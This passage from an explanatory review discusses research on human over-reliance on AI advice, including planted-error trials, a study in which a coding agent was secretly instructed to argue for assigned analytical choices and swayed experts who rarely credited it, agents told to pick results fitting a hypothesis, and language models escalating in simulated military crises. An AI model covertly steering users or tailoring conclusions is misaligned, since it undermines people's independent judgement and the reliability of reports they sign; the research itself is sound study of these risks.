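The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. People opened the chat, which was optional, on 52.8% of these puzzles. If the bad advice affected only people who opened it, it turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those consultations, which is still a large effect.

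Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

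The accuracy figures are less encouraging:

| Puzzles answered correctly | Control group | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given rewards and feedback did much better than the control group on every kind of puzzle, including the one each participant solved without the chatbot. With wrong advice, the control group scored 11.7 points lower than on the unaided puzzle, and the rewarded group scored 18.7 points lower. People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so wrong advice can lower their scores further. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so the larger drop may be noise, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

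The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Participants learned from immediate feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, which users of real systems rarely find out so quickly.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can also decline to answer. A doctor can order another test or refer the patient, and an official can ask for more evidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

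The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it nearly always did. In most of the experiments, participants could decide for each question whether to ask the model. Without money at stake, people who had no AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of questions, depending on the experiment, compared with 1% to 6% for people who had it.

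People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, with no money at stake, people were right on 27.5% of questions without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

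In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The payments made people ask the AI a little less often, and accuracy among those who had it rose by five to seven percentage points. But people with the AI still declined only 2% to 8% of questions. In the experiment that measured confidence, they lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about one cent for people without the AI.

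In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. Without payments, people declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% when no answer appeared. So the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That goes too far, since participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right, and anyone used to such a model might reasonably have expected a good answer. The participants misjudged this particular tool, but that doesn't mean they abandoned judgement altogether. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If it were, answering more questions would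 often be an improvement.

### From planted errors to real ones

The researchers planted errors far more often than most real tools make them. Half of the recommendations given to one group of Qazi's physicians were wrong, and the chatbot was wrong in about half of its answers to the puzzles and nearly all of its answers about films. A tool that is wrong less often should cause a smaller average loss, even if each wrong answer does as much damage.

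Qazi and colleagues found an average loss of 18.3 points when the model's advice was wrong in half the cases. This implies a loss of about 37 points in each case with an error, assuming the errors had no effect on the other cases. If the loss per error stayed the same, the average loss at an error rate of 5% would be 0.05 × 37, or about 1.8 points, with a range from 1.0 to 2.7 because of the uncertainty in the original estimate.

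This loss is measured against advice with no planted errors. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to compare it with having no model, which means also counting the gains from right advice. The first puzzle experiment allows that calculation because it included people with no chatbot.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Diagnosis trial: change compared with unaltered advice | Puzzle experiment: change compared with no advice |
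|---|---|---|
| 50% | −18.3 points | +5.5 points |
| 20% | −7.3 points | +17.3 points |
| 5% | −1.8 points | +23.2 points |
| 1% | −0.4 points | +24.8 points |

On these figures, the chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before people did better at the puzzles without it. Even when half its answers were wrong, people who had it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it.

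This result is so favorable to the model because people are bad at these puzzles and often reach the same wrong answers unaided. Correct advice adds little when people are already good at a task. If a doctor is right 90% of the time, it can raise her accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 40 points, the model does more harm than good once it is wrong in more than one case in five.

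The assumption that each wrong answer does the same damage at any error rate is doubtful. When half the advice is wrong, an attentive doctor may well become suspicious. At an error rate of 5%, she might see 20 sound recommendations before a bad one, and by then she may have stopped checking. In that case, 1.8 points is too low. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong instructions, even though it gave only six in 100 events.

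There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. Physicians who noticed a planted error may have started to reject good advice in other cases. If so, part of the 18.3 points came from cases with sound advice, and the loss in each case with an error was less than 37 points. Real errors also tend to occur in hard cases, which the doctor might have got wrong without the model. And some real errors are trivial, while the planted ones were all clinically significant.

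The 5% error rate is only an example, and some systems are wrong more often. After a second review, Home Office specialists still failed 15% of the asylum summaries they checked. Small average losses also add up. If a health service used a model for a million diagnoses a year, a 1.8-point loss in accuracy would mean about 18,000 more wrong diagnoses than with error-free advice, though perhaps still fewer than with no model.

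Real work differs from these experiments in other ways too. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called his experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. He also argued that researchers should let people decide whether to open a live chatbot, because showing everyone a prepared answer is a different situation. His participants left the chat closed on nearly half the puzzles. In the Kenyan clinics, where the advice appeared unrequested, officers often disregarded alerts that were sound.

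*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for signs of physicians copying from a chatbot in real consultations. The trial compared notes by physicians who had help from the chatbot, PreA, which produces an assessment before the consultation, with notes by physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

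The comparison of physicians' notes is reassuring, but it could easily miss over-reliance on PreA. If PreA was usually right, physicians who copied its assessment would often write much the same thing as physicians who reasoned for themselves. Over-reliance would show up only in the cases where PreA was wrong, and the comparison looked at all the notes together.

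## Who decides when no answer can be checked, as in policy analysis and military planning?

Trials that plant errors in a model's advice need cases with known answers, and many important decisions have none. Suppose a ministry asks an analyst whether a farming subsidy works. She can measure success by harvest per hectare or harvest per pound spent, and she can count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. Competent economists would disagree about both choices. If she accepts a model's suggestion each time, she hasn't followed wrong advice, because none of the options was wrong, so there is no way to calculate an over-reliance rate from her choices.

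Researchers can still measure how far the model influenced her. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a paper from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin flipped a coin to decide which option an AI agent would favour. An agent here is a program in which a language model writes and runs code as well as answering questions. As in an error-injection trial, random assignment means that a large difference between the groups' choices must come from the agent.

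Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. The agent's influence is *a* − *b*, which is 0 if analysts ignore the agent and 1 if they always follow it. If the agent favours A for half the analysts and B for the other half, analysts agree with it in (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 of cases, which is 50% even when the agent has no influence.

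### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate the effects of a programme or treatment. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that offered a subsidised advisory service, which farms could choose to join. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% to justify the service. The analysts had to estimate the gain and recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

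They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions they faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
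| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

Hidden instructions told the agent which option to argue for on each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly supported a different option.

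On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, an influence of 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, participants would have made the opposite choice in about 72% of these cases if the coin had landed the other way.

| Registered outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
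| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommendation that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after having taken a side | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no influence. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the trial does not establish that arguing for a recommendation directly changed it. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst whose estimate clears the board's threshold will usually recommend extending the service, so the agent could affect the conclusion without ever arguing for it. The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis of about 50 recommendations, so it is less reliable than the result for the analytical decisions.

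The agent influenced participants by "making the case for only one option", a phrase KIberblick quotes from the paper, and not by deceiving them about the data. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. On 77% of the decisions, it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants did take a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

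Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest were not necessarily hiding something, since people defending a statistical method normally give reasons for it, whoever suggested it, and they may have found the agent's reasons convincing. But anyone reading those justifications would have had little chance of seeing how much the agent had contributed.

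### How far the result carries

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist with long experience of such programmes might have had firmer views on how to weight the farms. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less, although IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

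Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which leaves room to choose tests that suit the data. This matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation. With 50 people, the trial was also too small to measure a modest effect precisely. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent, though the main finding does not make the agent look good.

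This agent had instructions to take a side, so its behavior doesn't show whether an ordinary agent would push as hard. When the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it does have preferences of its own on these questions. But it had nobody to persuade in those runs, and an agent without instructions to take a side might set out both options more fairly when an analyst asks.

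### Is it a fault to follow a reasonable suggestion?

The participants arguably did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, the agent's arguments were honest, and an hour is too short to agonise over every choice. People also defer to each other in this way. KIberblick compares the effect to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a meeting tends to pull later ones towards it.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison deserves less weight than the four registered outcomes because it is not one of them. But if it is roughly right, an analyst who refused the agent's help to protect her independence would probably write a worse report.

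Two options can be equally sound statistically and still favour different people. In an analysis for a farming cooperative's board, weighting by production describes mostly the largest farms, while counting every farm equally describes the typical member. The cooperative might care a great deal about that difference and would expect its lead analyst to have considered it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) states the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

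If the analyst considered both weightings and found the agent's argument better, she made the decision. If she never considered the alternative, she can't warn the board that its conclusion may depend on the weighting, and the fault is that omission, not her agreement with the agent. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under different ones. By that standard, the 39% of decisions where participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives are more worrying than the 86% agreement.

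One of the registered outcomes, which comes closer to measuring an actual mistake, is how often participants estimate a gain well above the board's threshold but still recommend ending the service. Such a recommendation conflicts with the participant's own estimate and at least needs an explanation. The agent's preference seemed to make these conflicts more common, by 23 points, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on.

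### When thousands of analysts ask the same model

In the trial, the coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly between the options. A real agent with a consistent preference would push everyone the same way. If analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions, independently of the others, any particular combination would appear in 1 of 16 reports, or about 6%. If they all used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, about 55% of reports (0.86⁴) would share one combination. Each analyst could defend her choices, and a reader comparing the reports would see impressive agreement.

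Analysts who rely on the same model can lose the information in their disagreements. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did and nine did not. Anyone who sees all 29 results learns that the answer depends partly on the method. If every team had taken its method from the same model, they might all have agreed, even though the evidence was no stronger. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus and think it could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

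It is less clear whether agents are so uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two of them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, each did the whole analysis 20 times without human help or memory of earlier runs. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

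The agents used a range of methods. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. The researchers coded each model on 174 decisions and measured the share of choices that pairs of models from the same group had in common. The median overlap was about 45% for both the human teams and Claude Code, and 70% for Codex. In all three groups, the most common result was no clear effect of immigration in either direction.

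The agents did vary less than human teams in some of their choices. Claude Code restricted the analysis to the same 13 countries in half its runs, compared with 30% of Codex runs and 25% of human teams. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe. The selection of countries was one of the choices that produced much of the disagreement between human teams. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both sets of results also differed from the human teams' in the same direction, which suggests a shared tendency.

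These results conflict less with the 91% figure than they seem to, because the two studies counted different things. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent fitted, including the many that only checked its main result, while Herdağdelen and colleagues counted the choices behind the main result. An agent can run a wide range of checks on a very predictable main analysis. For example, Claude Code's standard approach put both the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow into its main model, which none of the 342 models from the sampled human teams did. A minister reads the main result, so uniformity there matters more than variety in the checks. The study also had no human analysts taking the agents' advice, so it can't show how much of the agents' variety would survive in the reports that people sign.

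### The opposite danger

A model that gives users whatever conclusion they want would produce a lot of disagreement that isn't useful. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment but told the models to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mostly because it did not state in advance what would count as support. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

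Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration undermined support for social policy had no detectable effect on their estimates or conclusions. By contrast, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that giving agents different personas was enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between researchers of different ideologies. Differences in the prompts or the agents may explain these conflicting results, which make any general claim about how easily a user's beliefs influence agents seem premature.

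Reviewers would struggle to catch the problem. Although the agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, a majority of independent human experts approved 78% of them, and an AI reviewer approved 86%. Each report was defensible on its own, and the experts could not see the other analyses the agent could have run.

Bertran and colleagues found that the choice of model matters too. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, and discarded the one-third that failed an automated audit. In the remaining analyses, changing only the model could still shift how often the results supported the hypothesis. A ministry that buys one model for all its analysts may therefore unintentionally bias some of its conclusions. Vaguely worded requests probably make this worse. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that framing has less effect when the user specifies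 exactly what the analysis should estimate.

Agents also make it easier to test how much a conclusion depends on the method, since running an agent 29 times is practical for a policy question, while commissioning 29 teams rarely is. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of results instead of a single one. This helps only if the runs differ on the choices that matter, so taking them all from one model with one prompt would be unwise.

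### What militaries are known to use

Some military questions, such as whether an aircraft on a radar screen is a civilian airliner, have right answers, even if they come too late. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe how the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Planning is more like the farming trial. If a commander holds fire and the crisis passes, nobody can find out what a warning shot would have done.

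Kahn and colleagues describe Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and select targets, in more detail than any other military system. Before 2026, an army unit with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as a combination of computer vision, machine learning and data integration, so its use in the war is not evidence that officers took advice from a language model.

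The evidence on language models is much weaker here. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes their potential for quickly drafting courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander, but a technical paper about such a system is a poor guide to what any army does with one. Kahn and colleagues also list intelligence collection among the uses of military decision support in general, but this does not establish what language models do for intelligence analysts. Official records or detailed reporting would be needed to show which tasks the models perform, and whether an officer sees a summary, a ranked list of plans or a single recommendation.

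Evidence on how military users respond to AI advice is also limited. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify a target, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of similar members of the public, whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed earlier. Military training may explain this, but cadets differ from the public in other ways too. The task also had a right answer, so the result may not apply to planning.

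### Experts and models in simulated crises

Researchers know more about how language models behave when the models make the decisions themselves. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a crisis game in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended how to respond and when to use a new AI-controlled weapon, and in the next move recommended what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers designed the game to have no best action.

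Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. In each game, one model wrote a discussion between six imaginary experts and then chose from the same 21 actions as the real teams. For 16 of the actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed fairly large differences.

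In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, and GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often than the other two. GPT-3.5 also fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

The imaginary discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony", were poor substitutes for a real meeting. Teams made up entirely of pacifists did not behave significantly differently from teams of aggressive sociopaths. A planner who asks a model to play the sceptics may therefore mistake one repeated opinion for several different ones.

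*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier simulations in which five models played out a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear. The review also describes a comparison of seven models on 400 scenarios, in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models, and current ones may behave differently. The finding that models differ on the same scenarios is probably more durable, and it means that a military's choice of supplier could affect the advice its planners get.

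None of the experts in the crisis game received advice from a model, so the comparison can't show whether a model would have changed their decisions. The effect would depend on what the model recommends and how often its advice determines the decision. Suppose experts alone would choose a strike in 40% of crises, and a model would recommend one in 70%. If the model determines 72% of decisions, as the agent did in the farming trial, the share of crises with a strike rises to about 62%. If it determines only 15%, the share rises to about 45%.

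Lamparth and colleagues measured something like the 40% and the 70%, but not the influence that connects them. The farming trial may not be a good guide to that influence, because military staffs argue over plans in groups, know their subject and answer to a chain of command. They may also have far less than an hour. A crisis game in which a coin flip set the adviser's preference would measure the influence on experts, though only in a game. These studies don't measure how often a model's preference changed the outcome for real policy recommendations and military plans.

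## Why do people over-rely, and who does so most?

Many researchers attribute over-reliance to how the mind works. People have limited attention, drift towards the first answer they see, and avoid the effort of careful thought. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people choose, not always consciously, whether an answer is worth checking. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking gets easier or the reward for accuracy increases. Evidence supports both accounts, and they are compatible, since checking also takes more effort when a person is tired.

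### Time pressure and anchoring

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The system, an image detector rather than a language model, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers did not plant these errors.

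An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The study defined automation bias as changing a correct unaided answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate, which happened in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%). In 29 others, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. The experts' average error still fell with AI assistance, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

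The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the over-reliance rates in error-injection trials. It may also include some mistakes that the AI did not cause. Estimates of this kind are known to vary widely, and no group repeated the task without advice, so we can't tell how many experts would have crossed the 25% line anyway.

A countdown did not make over-reliance more common, although it should have if limited attention were the cause. There were 19 such errors in 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 in 280 without. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, but with only 19 cases on each side that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure gave the AI more influence in general. On a version of the weight of advice that always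 falls between 0 and 1, the experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without, a statistically significant difference. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased dependence on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

The pathologists also showed signs of anchoring. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55). This alone does not prove bias, because averaging two competent estimates is usually sensible. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when doing so made their estimates worse, although they moved less when its advice was poor.

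*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gives a clearer example, from an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10 and was asked what mark it deserved. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, teachers missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points when it was 8 and 1.9 points when it was 2. All the teachers saw the 5 first, so part of this error may be ordinary variation in marking, but anchoring on the 5 probably explains much of it.

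### Agreement and confident wording

People have little reason to reconsider their first thought when advice matches it. The pathologists reversed their earlier judgement to agree with the AI about the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 cases. Rosbach and colleagues thought the pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. The pathologists also felt more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale).

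Some of that confidence may be unjustified, because agreement is weak evidence if the person and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time but are right in only 80% of cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and did no better on average with them. So people can undervalue a system's advice in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them.

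The evidence on fluent and confident wording is the thinnest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and used another model to label how the wrong answers were worded. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures are approximate, and a second labelling model put Anthropic's at 26%. The study didn't label the right answers, so it is unclear whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. About 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, which a reader could not spot without redoing the task. The study didn't test how people responded to the answers, so it doesn't show that confident wording misleads anyone.

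What people are told about a system does affect how readily they follow its advice. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues told some cadets that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still under way. The first group changed their answers 8.5% of the time and the second group 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in ordinary life, where a tested system is usually better. In this experiment, however, the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions.

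### The cost of checking

Even an alert and unbiased person would leave some answers unchecked, because checking takes time. Let *e* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *e* > *C* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error does damage equal to 500 minutes of work. Checking is then worth the time only if the model's error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%. The average check saves 20 minutes of work if the model is wrong 5% of the time, but only 4 minutes, less than the check takes, if it is wrong 1% of the time.

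The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an error did damage equivalent to losing 50,000 minutes, checking would be worthwhile even if only one answer in 8,000 were wrong. But the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the loss. An official who would lose only 50 minutes over a mistake has a threshold of 12.5%, however much the claimant loses. Fear of being blamed for overriding the system may further discourage checking, and the law can add to that fear.

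Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, where following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when right answers earned more money. Rewards reduced it in Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" experiments too. This is good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and rewards, but it doesn't show that people weigh them correctly. A maze is also far easier to check than a diagnosis.

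The effort needed for checking also varies greatly between uses. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool for extracting fields can be worthwhile even if someone reviews all its output, because checking a field takes much less effort than finding it. Full review removes the saving when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as it does when someone checks asylum summaries for omissions.

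### Why better models get less checking

As a model improves, its error rate may fall below the threshold, and then a sensible user stops checking. The table again assumes that a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error wastes 500 minutes.

| Model's error rate | Does checking pay? | Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 50 | 10 |
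| 2% | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| 1.2% | No | 12 | 12 |
| 1% | No | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | No | 1 | 1 |

As many errors get through with the model that is wrong 1% of the time as with the one that is wrong 5% of the time. Users of the more accurate model save 5,000 minutes of checking per 1,000 answers, but the people affected by the decisions are no safer. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.2% triples the number of errors that get through. On these figures the user is still behaving sensibly, because the time saved is worth more than the extra damage, but the damage may fall on someone else.

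*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyses the case where people choose how long to check a model's output. When the model improves, they check for less time but miss errors at the same rate, until the model is good enough that they stop checking. In the paper's example, someone who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but everyone together loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors come to light. Underrating the model by the same factor leads to a loss of about 7 minutes.

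Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked nine figures in each business brief against company filings. It missed no errors when told the drafts' true error rate, but when told that they contained a tenth of their true number of errors, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

People seldom know a model's error rate and have to guess it from experience or published scores. Kelly and colleagues show how a high score can mislead. The best five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single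 tries, but 29.4 points behind on whole groups. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the similar ones. Since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, the exact figures may not carry over to case notes.

A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a user can stop checking. If errors are independent, a model with a 5% error rate, four times the threshold in the example, will give 20 correct answers in a row about 36% of the time. By Lijo's method, a user would need to check about 240 answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.25%. Few people keep count that long, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic claims based on benchmarks can lead them to stop sooner.

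Rare errors are also harder to find, even for someone who does check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets more accurate. In the example, if rarity cut the share of errors caught from 80% to 40%, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile would double to 2.5%. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

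### Deference and overcorrection

People also often reject good advice. In the West Point experiment, cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of the trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed, and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. For members of the public of similar age and education, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%. Both groups had given their own answer first, which tends to make people stick to that answer.

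The Greek teachers' behaviour depended on whether the mark of 5 they were shown was too harsh or too generous. Goulas and colleagues told about half of them that it came from an AI grader instead of a colleague. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected the AI less than they corrected a colleague, and their marks missed the fair one by 1.6 points instead of 1.4. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, teachers corrected the AI slightly more on average, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that teachers overcorrect an AI's mistakes.

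Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too sweeping, because the teachers deferred more to the AI than to a human only when the grader was too strict. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence is tentative. The teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own mark, so they may have rated it highly because they had just agreed with it. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI label increased deference by raising perceived ability.

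Seeing a system fail makes people less willing to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people undervalued the tool much more when it had made one error than when it had made five. They may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, or disliked the gamble. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

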